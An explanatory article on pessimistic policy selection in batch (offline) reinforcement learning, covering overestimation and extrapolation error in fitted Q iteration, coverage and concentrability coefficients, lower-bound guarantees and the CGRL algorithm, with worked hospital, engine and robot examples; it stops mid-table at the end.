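# Pessimistic policy selection in batch reinforcement learning

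## The problem of choosing a policy from recorded data

Batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, is the task of learning how to act from a fixed set of recorded decisions and their outcomes, with no chance to try anything out first. Pessimistic policy selection is a family of methods for this task that rank ways of acting by the result the records can guarantee rather than the one that looks most likely.

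Institutions need to choose a policy from recorded data when experiments cost too much or put people at risk. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) mentions a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a central bank that cannot try out interest rates to see their effects. Such institutions do have records of their past decisions.

### States, actions and returns

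For example, the staff of a hospital ward that treats a severe infection might record each patient's blood pressure, temperature, kidney function and other readings every morning. These readings make up the *state*, and the treatment for that day is the *action*. The *reward* is a number that scores the day, such as 1 if the patient ends it stable and 0 otherwise. The next morning's readings are the next state. A state, action, reward and next state form one *transition*, and the data consist of many transitions from many patients.

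A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. The doctors whose decisions are in the records also followed a policy, or more likely a mixture of policies, called the *behaviour policy*.

The usual mathematical model is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, the probabilities of the starting states and a discount factor (explained below). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. This is a strong assumption for a hospital ward. If doctors reacted to something nobody wrote down, such as how grey the patient looked, the records violate the assumption and every method that relies on it can give wrong results.

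The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects, averaged over chance. The number of steps over which rewards count is the *horizon*. Where a task has no fixed end, a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 keeps the total finite by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a daily reward of at most 1, no policy on the ward can have a return above $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead add little to the return, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as a rough horizon.

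The *value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$, taking action $a$, and then following policy $\pi$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best possible policy. If the hospital knew $Q^*$, it could solve its problem by giving the treatment with the highest value in each state.

### Fitted Q iteration

The function $Q^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation,

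$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In words, today's treatment is worth today's reward plus the discounted value of the best treatment tomorrow. A *Bellman backup* puts some other function $Q$ into the right-hand side and takes the result as the new estimate. Each exact backup shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$, so repeated backups converge to $Q^*$ from any starting guess.

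An exact backup needs the transition probabilities, which the hospital does not have. *Fitted Q iteration* replaces the expectation with a regression on the records. The standard account is *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005), which named the procedure, though Ernst and colleagues had described it in an earlier paper. The method needs a set of transitions and any regression algorithm, and makes no particular assumption about how the transitions were collected.

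1. Start with an estimate $\hat Q_0$ that equals zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, compute a target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q_{N-1}(s',a')$, from the estimate of the round before.
3. Fit the regression with the pairs $(s,a)$ as inputs and the targets as outputs. The fitted function is $\hat Q_N$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds, then read off the policy: in each state, take the action with the highest estimate.

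In the first round the targets are the rewards, so $\hat Q_1$ predicts today's reward. In the second round, $\hat Q_2$ predicts the rewards for today and tomorrow, and each later round adds another day. Every round uses the same inputs with new targets.

Ernst and colleagues suggest choosing the number of rounds, $N$, from a bound on the loss due to stopping early, $2\gamma^N B_r/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $B_r$ is the largest possible reward. For the ward, 73 rounds bring this below 0.1. But the bound applies to the policy that $N$ exact backups would give, so it excludes the errors caused by limited data, which are the main problem.

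Fitted Q iteration is the typical *standard batch method*. It estimates values from the data and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Ernst and colleagues found that ensembles of regression trees extracted good policies on several control problems. A regression also lets the hospital estimate values for patients who resemble earlier ones without matching them exactly, which a table of averages could not do. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2013) note in *Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning based on the Synthesis of Artificial Trajectories* that the usual methods for continuous states depend on fitted functions of this kind.

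### How overestimates arise and spread

The maximum in step 2 tends to overestimate the true value. Suppose ten drugs all have a true value of 5 for some type of patient, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 6.5. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the expected maximum of noisy estimates is never below the maximum of their expectations. More actions or more noise make this bias larger. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias that grows with both, though for a simple test problem and for Q-learning, a relative of fitted Q iteration that updates its estimates one transition at a time.

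Actions missing from the records are a more serious source of error. Suppose the doctors always gave drug A to patients with failing kidneys and never drug B. For these patients, the true value of drug A is 5 and that of drug B is 2. But drug B did well in the healthier patients who received it, and the regression extrapolates from them to a value of 8. Step 2 then values the failing-kidney state at 8 instead of 5, so the target for every transition into that state is 2.7 too high. This inflates the estimated value of treatments that tend to damage the kidneys. The final policy also gives drug B to patients with failing kidneys, who would do better on drug A.

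Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. They point out that the error can be negative, but that taking the maximum over estimated values turns it into a lasting upward bias. An agent that could still act would try drug B, see the poor result and lower its estimate, so optimism about the unknown can even be useful to it. A batch learner can't correct its estimates this way because it has only the recorded data. According to *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), small data sets make the problem worse because they leave out more actions and neural networks trained on them extrapolate less reliably.

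The errors then travel. Write $\zeta_k(s,a)$ for the absolute error of the estimate after round $k$, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ for the new error that the regression makes in that round. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe the accumulation with an inequality of this form (they put the maximum outside the expectation, but with random next states it belongs inside):

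$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

If every round adds a new error of size $e$ everywhere, the bound on the total error approaches $e/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $e$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and a hundred times $e$ at $\gamma=0.99$. An analyst who knows that no return can exceed 10 may cap the estimates at that value. The cap stops the estimates from exploding but does not restore the correct ranking of the treatments.

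The inequality covers both overestimates and underestimates, which the maximum affects differently. Lee's *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026) derives a sharper bound for underestimates than for overestimates. Both are upper bounds, so the errors in a particular run of the algorithm may not show this difference.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this problem by training an agent on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, using only data that another agent had collected. In one setup, both agents ran the same algorithm (DDPG, which uses neural networks for both the value function and the policy) and learned from the same transitions. The only difference was that one of them chose the actions. The other agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. It also failed when the data came from an expert, because it soon moved to non-expert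 actions that it wrongly rated higher. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem on a simulated running robot, where the true returns were negative but the estimates were large and positive. More data of the same kind did not close this gap.

Those agents are more complicated than fitted Q iteration, and unstable training of the networks may explain part of the damage. Rawat tested fitted Q iteration itself on a simulated pricing problem with 30 units of perishable stock, 20 periods and ten possible prices. The learned policy earned 24.7% of the best possible return, while imitating the recorded prices earned 96.8%. The comparison is harsh on fitted Q iteration because the recorded prices were already close to optimal and Rawat deliberately left out a common stabilising device. The learned policy's return stayed between 17% and 27% of the best possible when the recorded prices became nearly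 random. Missing actions could still be a cause, because 500 runs of 20 periods yield at most 10,000 transitions and the problem has 24,800 combinations of state and price, so even random prices leave most combinations unseen.

### Coverage and the concentrability coefficient

Regression keeps errors small on average over the recorded data, but the policy's performance depends on the errors at the states it visits. *Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning* (2026) makes this explicit in a bound that discounts each round's regression error and counts it at whatever states some sequence of policies could reach, whether or not the data contain them.

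To compare the two sets of places, one needs the *visit distribution* of a policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define it as

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr_\pi[s_t=s,\,a_t=a],$$

the discounted share of its time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Let $d^D(s,a)$ be the corresponding share in the distribution that generated the data. *Coverage* is how well $d^D$ represents $d^\pi$, and the *concentrability coefficient* measures it by the worst case:

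$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

It equals 1 when the two distributions agree and is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data distribution excludes. Definitions vary somewhat between papers. For example, Kumar and colleagues use an older version that compares the data with the states reachable after each number of steps under any sequence of allowed policies.

Rawat uses an example small enough to print in full. A firm has an engine with low or high mileage and must decide in each period whether to keep or replace it. The best policy is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one. The behaviour policy mostly replaced engines that were still good.

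| Mileage | Action | Share in the data distribution | Share under the best policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 9.5% | 69.0% | about 7.3 |
| Low | Replace | 85.8% | 0% | 0 |
| High | Keep | 0.5% | 0% | 0 |
| High | Replace | 4.2% | 31.0% | about 7.3 |

The coefficient $C_\pi$ is 7.318. In Jiang and Xie's bounds, the error in a policy's estimated return grows with $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$, where $n$ is the number of transitions. To get the same guarantee, the firm therefore needs about seven times as many transitions as it would with perfectly matched data.

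Rawat then runs fitted Q iteration on a finite log that has no transitions for replacement at high mileage and forty for each other state-action pair. The method values the missing pair at 0 instead of its true value of 4.31, so it keeps worn engines running. It also values keeping a low-mileage engine at 3.45 instead of 5.35, even though the log contains that pair. Both values are too low because this regression sets unsupported entries to zero. A different regression could have made them too high, since the data do not limit the error in either direction.

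For fitted Q iteration, covering the best policy is not enough. Let $\hat Q$ be the final estimate, $\hat\pi$ the policy read off from it, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\mathcal{T}$ the exact Bellman backup. Jiang and Xie show that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[\mathcal{T}\hat Q-\hat Q]+\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}[\hat Q-\mathcal{T}\hat Q]\Big).$$

The first expectation is large if the estimate is below its Bellman backup at the states and actions the best policy visits, and records of good doctors can keep it small. The second is large if the estimate is above its backup at those the *learned* policy visits. Nobody knows in advance which ones those will be, and taking the maximum over actions steers the policy towards overestimated ones.

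A guarantee fixed in advance must therefore assume that the data cover every policy the method might return. In an example from Jiang and Xie, each sequence of treatments leads to a different state. With two treatments and a horizon of 20 days, there are over a million sequences, and for any data distribution, some policy has a coefficient at least as large as the number of sequences. The coefficients can be far smaller in some environments with more structure, but a hospital cannot assume that it has such an environment.

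### Choosing by a lower bound

Pessimistic selection uses the data and stated assumptions to compute a guaranteed lower bound on each candidate policy's return, then picks the policy with the highest bound. A short proof shows that it is enough for the data to cover one good policy, a condition called *single-policy coverage*, to limit the loss.

A user of such a method has to supply the transitions, an assumption that makes bounds possible, and a confidence level. The assumption is necessary because records alone cannot limit the possible effects of an untried treatment. If the ward has only a few distinct states, assuming that outcomes are independent draws from fixed probabilities can be enough, because frequent pairs then have reliable averages. In a deterministic environment, the user may instead assume a limit on how fast rewards and next states change between similar situations (a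 Lipschitz constant). When the assumption is weak or there is little data, the bound can fall below zero, the lowest return possible on the ward. Such a bound is valid but *vacuous*, meaning that it gives the hospital no new information.

The confidence level is the probability with which the bounds must hold when chance determines which patients enter the records. Raising it has a fairly small effect on the margin of error, which grows by about half at most in Jiang and Xie's formulas when the level goes from 95% to 99.9%. A false assumption is more dangerous because the bound may then exceed the true return without any sign of it in the records.

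## Why maximising a lower bound limits the loss

The case for choosing by a lower bound rests on a short inequality. Let $L(\pi)$ be the lower bound that a method computes from the records for policy $\pi$. The bound is *valid* if it does not exceed the true return $J(\pi)$. The pessimistic choice $\hat\pi$ is the candidate with the highest bound. A *comparator policy* $\pi_c$ is any candidate against which the hospital wants to measure that choice, such as the best one, or the one its most experienced doctor follows. The *suboptimality* of the choice is the comparator's return minus its own. If the bounds are valid,

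$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_c)-L(\pi_c).$$

The hospital loses at most the amount by which the bound understates the comparator.

### The proof and its premises

The cleanest proof comes from Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*. It adds and subtracts the two lower bounds:

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)=[J(\pi_c)-L(\pi_c)]+[L(\pi_c)-L(\hat\pi)]+[L(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)].$$

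1. The first bracket is the right-hand side of the inequality, so it stays.
2. The second bracket is at most zero, because the comparator is one of the candidates and $\hat\pi$ has the highest bound of them all.
3. The third bracket is at most zero, because the bound for $\hat\pi$ is valid.

Dropping the last two brackets can only make the right-hand side larger, which gives the result.

Li and colleagues take the best policy as the comparator, but the proof works for any candidate. Jiang and Xie point out that using another comparator helps when the records cover the best policy poorly. Suppose the best policy on the ward has a return of 9 and a bound of only 2, while another policy has a return of 8 and a bound of 7.5. Comparing with the best policy limits the loss only to 7. If the other policy is the comparator instead, the chosen policy must have a return of at least 7.5, so it is at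 most 1.5 worse than the best.

Step 2 holds only if the comparator is among the candidates. A hospital that considers only small changes to current practice gets no guarantee about how its chosen policy compares with a radically different treatment plan. Step 2 also assumes that the search finds the policy with the highest lower bound. If the search stops at a policy whose bound is $\varepsilon$ below the highest, the limit on the loss grows by $\varepsilon$.

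The hardest premise to satisfy is that the bounds are valid. Step 3 uses this premise only for the chosen policy, but nobody knows which policy that will be before the data are in, and choosing the highest bound favours policies whose bounds came out too high by chance. If an analyst computes a separate 95% bound for each of 1,000 policies, on average up to 50 of the bounds may be too high, and the highest bound is quite likely to be one of them. The 95% must therefore be the probability that *all* the bounds hold at once, and the inequality may fail in the other 5% of cases.

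One way to get joint validity is to divide the 5% among the candidates, so that each of 1,000 bounds may fail with probability 0.005%. The usual margins grow only with the square root of a logarithm, so going from 2 candidates to 1,000 widens them by about 64%. The other way, which Li and colleagues use, is to build a set of possible environments that contains the true one with 95% probability. The bound for each policy is its lowest return in any environment in the set. If the set contains the true environment, every bound is valid, however many policies there are.

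### An example with two actions

Suppose all patients on the ward are alike, treatment takes a single day, and the reward is between 0 and 1. The hospital chooses between two actions, A and B. The records contain 1,000 patients who received A, with an average reward of 0.70, and 5 who received B, with an average of 0.90.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound for each. If an average comes from $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true mean is no lower than

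$$\text{average}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For joint confidence of 95%, each bound may fail with probability $\delta=0.025$.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,000 | 5 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Margin | 0.043 | 0.607 |
| Lower bound | 0.657 | 0.293 |

A standard batch method picks B and a pessimistic method picks A. If the bounds hold, A's mean reward is at least 0.657. No action can have a mean reward above 1, so A is at most 0.343 worse than B. Picking A can still be wrong. If the sample averages are exactly right, it loses 0.20 in reward per patient. The choice also depends on the amount of data. With 32 samples of B at the same average, B's bound would be 0.660 and the pessimistic method would pick B.

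### Overestimates and underestimates

A standard batch method ranks policies by an estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ that may be too high or too low. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, separate the damage from these two kinds of error. Their Theorem 1 holds for any choice that maximises a stand-in for the true objective. Written for policies, it is

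$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\inf_{\pi}\Big([J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)]+[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)]\Big)+\sup_{\pi}\big[\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big].$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest estimate, "inf" means the smallest value over all candidates, and "sup" means the largest. The proof uses the same three brackets as before, with $\hat J$ in place of $L$. The third bracket can now be positive, so the bound replaces it with the largest overestimate.

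The infimum is small if there is at least one good policy that the method does not underestimate by much. The supremum is small only if the method does not overestimate *any* policy by much. Suppose the best of 1,000 policies has a return of 8 and the method estimates it correctly. The method could underestimate all the others badly and still lose nothing. But if it gives a policy with a return of 2 an estimate of 8.5, it picks that policy and loses 6.

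In general, this bound cannot be improved. Take two options with true values 0 and 1 and give both an estimate of 1. The infimum is 0 and the supremum is 1, and the loss is also 1 if the tie goes to the worse option. (The printed proof gives the tie to the better option, which makes the loss 0, but this is only a slip.)

If every estimate is a valid lower bound, the supremum is at most zero, and the theorem reduces to the central inequality. But validity alone does not improve the choice of policy. Buckman and colleagues give the example of subtracting the same large constant from every estimate. On the ward, where no return can exceed 10, subtracting 10 from every estimated return may make all the bounds valid, but they would be vacuous and the ranking would not change. The *penalty*, the amount subtracted to allow for possible error, changes the choice only if it is larger for some policies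 than for others.

Decision analysts call the tendency to pick an overestimated option the *optimiser's curse*, a term Buckman and colleagues take from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. It explains why the highest estimate among the ten equally good drugs averaged 6.5 instead of 5. Regression can make the errors worse, but the curse occurs even with a plain table of averages.

Buckman and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 actions that each pay either 0 or 1. The first pays 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the other 999 does so with probability 0.01. The data contain 10,000 samples of the first action and one sample of each of the others. The first action's average is almost certainly below 1, because a single 0 in 10,000 samples is enough. At least one of the others almost certainly paid 1 in its only sample, so its average is 1. A standard method therefore picks a bad action with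 probability above 99.99%, and more samples of the first action would not help. With joint 95% Hoeffding bounds, the first action has a lower bound of about 0.97 and all the others have lower bounds below zero, so a pessimistic method picks the first.

The data in that example are very lopsided, but the problem persists in an example from Li and colleagues where every action gets more samples as the data set grows. The first action always gives a reward of 0.99 and makes up about half of the data. The others give 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each is about half as common as the one before. At almost any sample size, some action will have appeared only about once, and a single reward of 1 puts its average above 0.99. With 30 actions, the standard method's expected loss stays above 0.02 up to about a billion samples. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over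 the square root of the sample size.

### Moving between the two methods

To turn Theorem 1 into a guarantee, one needs a limit on the estimation errors. Let $u(\pi)$ be a number that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error in $\hat J(\pi)$, for all policies at once. Theorem 2 of Buckman and colleagues covers what they call naïve methods, which take the estimates at face value:

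$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\inf_\pi\big([J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)]+u(\pi)\big)+\sup_\pi u(\pi).$$

Theorem 3 covers methods that maximise $\hat J(\pi)-\alpha u(\pi)$, where the weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (full penalty). Buckman and colleagues call these methods *uncertainty-aware*. The penalised estimate can be too low by at most $(1+\alpha)u(\pi)$ and too high by at most $(1-\alpha)u(\pi)$. Putting both limits into Theorem 1 gives

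$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\inf_\pi\big([J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)]+(1+\alpha)u(\pi)\big)+(1-\alpha)\sup_\pi u(\pi).$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is Theorem 2. At $\alpha=1$ the supremum disappears, but the good policy's uncertainty counts twice, once because its value may be underestimated and once because the penalty subtracts it.

In the example with 1,000 actions, two-sided Hoeffding limits at 95% joint confidence give $u=0.023$ for the first action. For the other actions, the limits exceed 1, the largest possible error, so $u=1$.

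| Weight $\alpha$ | Term for the good action | Term for the worst-known action | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 1.000 | 1.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.046 |

Without a penalty the bound is vacuous, since no loss can exceed 1, and the actual loss of 0.98 is nearly as bad.

Buckman and colleagues' bound is always lowest at $\alpha=1$, because raising $\alpha$ adds a multiple of the good policy's uncertainty and removes the same multiple of the largest uncertainty, which is at least as large. They remark that the best weight generally lies between the two extremes. This does not follow from the bound, but it may still be true of actual returns, because real errors are often much smaller than their limits. In this example, a weight of only 0.02 would be enough to make the method pick the first action.

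The formula that Buckman and colleagues offer for computing the uncertainty doesn't fully meet the theorems' requirements. The theorems require bounds that hold for every policy at once, and each policy has its own value function. The formula, derived from Hoeffding's inequality, gives bounds that hold for all states and actions, but only for one value function fixed in advance. An analyst who wants the full guarantee has to use somewhat wider margins.

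### How much the data must cover

A policy's uncertainty is small if the records contain enough transitions for the states and actions it visits. Because of the supremum, the guarantee for standard methods is useful only if this is true of every candidate, whereas with the full penalty it only has to be true of one good policy. The bounds for the other policies must still be valid, but they can be arbitrarily loose, because a policy with a needlessly low bound just isn't chosen.

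The same difference appears in the concentrability coefficients. In Jiang and Xie's results, the bound on the loss from maximising estimates grows with the square root of the largest coefficient of any candidate policy, while the pessimistic bound grows with the square root of the comparator's coefficient. The best policy for Rawat's engines had a coefficient of about 7.3. Keeping a high-mileage engine made up only 0.5% of the data distribution, so a policy that nearly always did this could have a coefficient close to 200. If that policy is a candidate, the bound for maximising estimates could be about five times larger than the pessimistic bound with the best policy as comparator.

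*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the common coverage assumptions by strength. The strongest is that every state-action pair that some policy can reach has a positive probability of appearing in the data. With 1,000 states and ten treatments, the rarest pair can then make up at most about one transition in 10,000. The next strongest is a finite limit on the coefficients of all policies. The weakest is that the data distribution includes every pair that one optimal policy visits. Yin and colleagues consider this arguably the least one can assume and still learn the optimal value accurately. A hospital that only wants to match a good policy can assume even less, since that policy doesn't have to be optimal.

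Limiting the loss this way does not require a good behaviour policy. Buckman and colleagues consider a data set with a few records from an expert and many from someone who acted at random. A method that imitates the average recorded behaviour gets worse as the random records accumulate. An uncertainty-aware method should still perform about as well as the expert, because the extra records do not add uncertainty about the expert's policy.

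### Whether real tasks resemble the bad case

Theorem 2 only limits the loss from above, so a standard method may do much better than the bound. Buckman and colleagues argue that on most real tasks it will not. They observe that bad policies far outnumber good ones and that the data leave the values of most policies highly uncertain. A standard method will therefore probably overestimate several policies and choose one of them, which is likely to be bad because most policies are.

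This is a claim about typical tasks, not a theorem. Its weakest point is the assumption that having many policies creates many chances of a large overestimate. The errors in the 1,000-action example are independent, but policies in a task with many states share most of their errors. For example, a table-based method evaluates all of the roughly $10^{30}$ deterministic policies for a ward with 100 states and two treatments from the same 200 state-treatment pairs. Records that cover those pairs well therefore cover every policy. The argument is much stronger when the records leave out many pairs, because a standard method can then pick an overestimated treatment in many states.

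The argument also treats a policy's estimate as weak evidence of the policy's quality, but a regression that extrapolates sensibly may rank untried treatments roughly in the right order. A regression may also *underestimate* the best policy, as it did with Rawat's engine log, where a penalty would not have helped because the log did not cover that policy.

As evidence, Buckman and colleagues note that researchers have often seen overestimation on standard benchmarks for neural-network methods, usually alongside poor performance. That fits the argument, but unstable training could cause both. They also cite Atari results in which standard methods did well with very large and varied data sets but collapsed with smaller or less varied ones. In one game in their own experiments, a standard method beat the pessimistic one on partly random data. The argument is therefore most convincing for narrow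 data, such as the records of a ward where all doctors follow the same guidelines.

Worst-case comparisons do not show which rule is best either. Li and colleagues cite a result that, for problems with a single state, pessimistic, standard and even optimistic rules are equally good in the worst case, and each beats the other two on some problems. This is consistent with the central inequality, because in the worst case the data may barely contain the best action, and then the pessimistic guarantee is weak too. Pessimism has a provable advantage when the data cover a good policy.

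### Why optimism works when the agent can try again

Agents that can still experiment often do the opposite and choose the policy with the highest *upper* bound $U(\pi)$. If the upper bounds are valid, then $J(\pi^*)\le U(\pi^*)\le U(\hat\pi)$, and so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le U(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi).$$

The loss now depends on the uncertainty about the policy the agent chose, and using that policy gives the agent data that reduce this uncertainty. In the pessimistic inequality, the loss bound depends instead on the uncertainty about the comparator, which the existing records must already make small.

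In the example with two actions, the upper bound is 0.743 for A and 1 for B, so an optimistic agent tries B. Suppose the true mean reward is 0.30 for B and 0.70 for A. If the new rewards average 0.30, B's upper bound falls below A's after 16 more patients (a little later with the wider margins that repeated checking requires). The agent then goes back to A, having lost about 6.4 in total reward. A hospital that adopts B from the records alone, with no plan to revise the policy, loses an average of 0.40 per patient for as long as it uses B.

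## Computing the bound when the environment is smooth and deterministic

The central inequality starts from valid lower bounds, and how to compute them depends on what the analyst knows about the environment. The calculation is easiest to follow in a *deterministic* environment, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same reward and next state. A robot moving on a smooth floor is nearly deterministic, unlike a hospital ward. Because nothing in a deterministic environment is random, the bounds hold with certainty rather than at some confidence level.

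*A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) describes an algorithm for this setting called CGRL (Cautious Generalization Reinforcement Learning). Given a starting state, it returns a *plan*, which is a fixed list of actions, and a lower bound on the plan's return.

### What the analyst has to know

Let $f(s,a)$ be the next state and $\rho(s,a)$ the reward after action $a$ in state $s$. The analyst knows neither function but has $n$ recorded transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s'_i)$, with at least one for every action. The number of actions is finite, the task lasts $T$ steps, and the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards. States are vectors of numbers, such as positions on a map, and $\|s-\tilde s\|$ is the distance between states $s$ and $\tilde s$.

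The assumption that makes bounds possible is that both functions are *Lipschitz continuous*, which limits how fast they can change between nearby states:

$$\|f(s,a)-f(\tilde s,a)\|\le L_f\|s-\tilde s\|,\qquad |\rho(s,a)-\rho(\tilde s,a)|\le L_\rho\|s-\tilde s\|.$$

If two states are 0.1 apart, the same action gives rewards that differ by at most $0.1L_\rho$ and next states that are at most $0.1L_f$ apart. The analyst has to supply both constants. Any constants that satisfy the inequalities are valid, but smaller ones give higher bounds. The inequalities compare the same action in two states, so a record of one action gives no information about another.

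### Rewards minus penalties for jumps

To bound the return of a plan $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ from state $s$, pick one recorded transition for each step, with the action that the plan prescribes there. These records usually don't join up, because one ends in a different state from the one where the next begins. Together they form a broken trajectory with a jump before each record. The bound adds up the recorded rewards and subtracts a penalty for every jump:

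$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[r_{i_t}-L_{Q_{T-t}}\,\|s'_{i_{t-1}}-s_{i_t}\|\Big],\qquad L_{Q_N}=L_\rho\big(1+L_f+\dots+L_f^{N-1}\big).$$

Here $i_t$ is the record for step $t$, and $s'_{i_{-1}}$ is the starting state $s$. The constant $L_{Q_N}$ is the penalty per unit of distance for a jump with $N$ steps left. Early jumps have a larger penalty than late ones because an error in the state can affect every later reward. A displacement of $d$ may become $L_fd$ after one step and $L_f^2d$ after two, and at each step the reward may be lower by $L_\rho$ times the current displacement.

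For the proof, let $Q_N(s,a)$ be the total reward over the last $N$ steps when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the rest of the plan.

1. With one step left, $Q_1$ is just the reward, so it changes by at most $L_\rho$ per unit of distance. With one more step to go, moving the state by $d$ changes the immediate reward by at most $L_\rho d$ and the next state by at most $L_fd$. The price therefore satisfies $L_{Q_{N+1}}=L_\rho+L_fL_{Q_N}$, which gives the sum above.
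2. The plan's return is $Q_T(s,a_0)$. It is at least $Q_T(s_{i_0},a_0)-L_{Q_T}\|s-s_{i_0}\|$, by step 1.
3. The record shows what happens at $s_{i_0}$, so $Q_T(s_{i_0},a_0)=r_{i_0}+Q_{T-1}(s'_{i_0},a_1)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from $s'_{i_0}$ with the next record until no steps remain.

Any chain of records gives a valid lower bound, so the method uses the chain with the highest bound. If the data contain a complete run of the plan from the starting state, all jumps in that chain are zero and the bound equals the true return. The plan with the highest bound is therefore at least as good as every complete run in the data from the same start.

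### A robot on a line

Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line and makes two moves, each one unit right or left. Both Lipschitz constants are 1. The data contain four transitions.

| Record | Position | Move | Reward | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Right | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.0 | Right | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | Left | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| D | −1.9 | Left | 1.3 | −2.9 |

A jump lowers the bound by 2 per unit of distance when two steps are left, and by 1 when one step is left. For two moves to the right, the best chain is A followed by B. A begins 0.1 from the robot's start and ends 0.1 from the start of B, so the bound is $0.5-2(0.1)+1.0-0.1=1.2$. For two moves to the left, the best chain is C followed by D. C begins at the robot's start and ends 0.9 from the start of D, so the bound is $0.6+1.3-0.9=1.0$.

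A standard method might use the reward of the nearest record at each step and ignore the distance to it. The table compares such estimates with the lower and upper bounds. To get the upper bounds, we use the same argument but add the penalties and take the chain with the lowest total.

| Plan | Nearest-record estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
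| Left, left | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Left, right | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Right, left | 1.1 | −0.2 | 2.4 |

Moving left twice has the higher estimated return, but moving right twice has the larger lower bound. The difference comes from record D, whose high reward was observed almost a full unit from where the robot would be. The reward at the robot's position could be as low as 0.4. Moving left twice may still be the better plan, but moving right twice guarantees a return of at least 1.2. Since no plan can return more than 2.4, the robot loses at most 1.2 by moving right.

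Fonteneau and colleagues suggest comparing the plan with the highest lower bound to the plan with the highest upper bound. If they are the same plan, further exploration may be unnecessary. In the example they differ, because the plan with the highest upper bound is to go right and then left, which has the lowest lower bound of all the plans.

### Finding the plan with the highest bound

With $m$ actions there are $m^T$ plans, which is too many to check one by one when the horizon is long. CGRL avoids this because the penalty for a jump depends only on the two records it connects and the number of steps left. The search can therefore keep one number per record, the value of the best chain that ends with it:

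$$V_0(j)=r_j-L_{Q_T}\|s-s_j\|,\qquad V_t(j)=r_j+\max_i\big[V_{t-1}(i)-L_{Q_{T-t}}\|s'_i-s_j\|\big].$$

The largest value of $V_{T-1}$ is the highest bound of any plan. Tracing the maxima backwards from it recovers the chain of records that gives this bound, and the actions in those records are the plan. This is a shortest-path problem with the signs reversed, and the procedure is the *Viterbi algorithm*, a standard way to find the best path through a layered graph.

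| Record | Best value after one step | Best value after two steps | Best record before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.0 | C |
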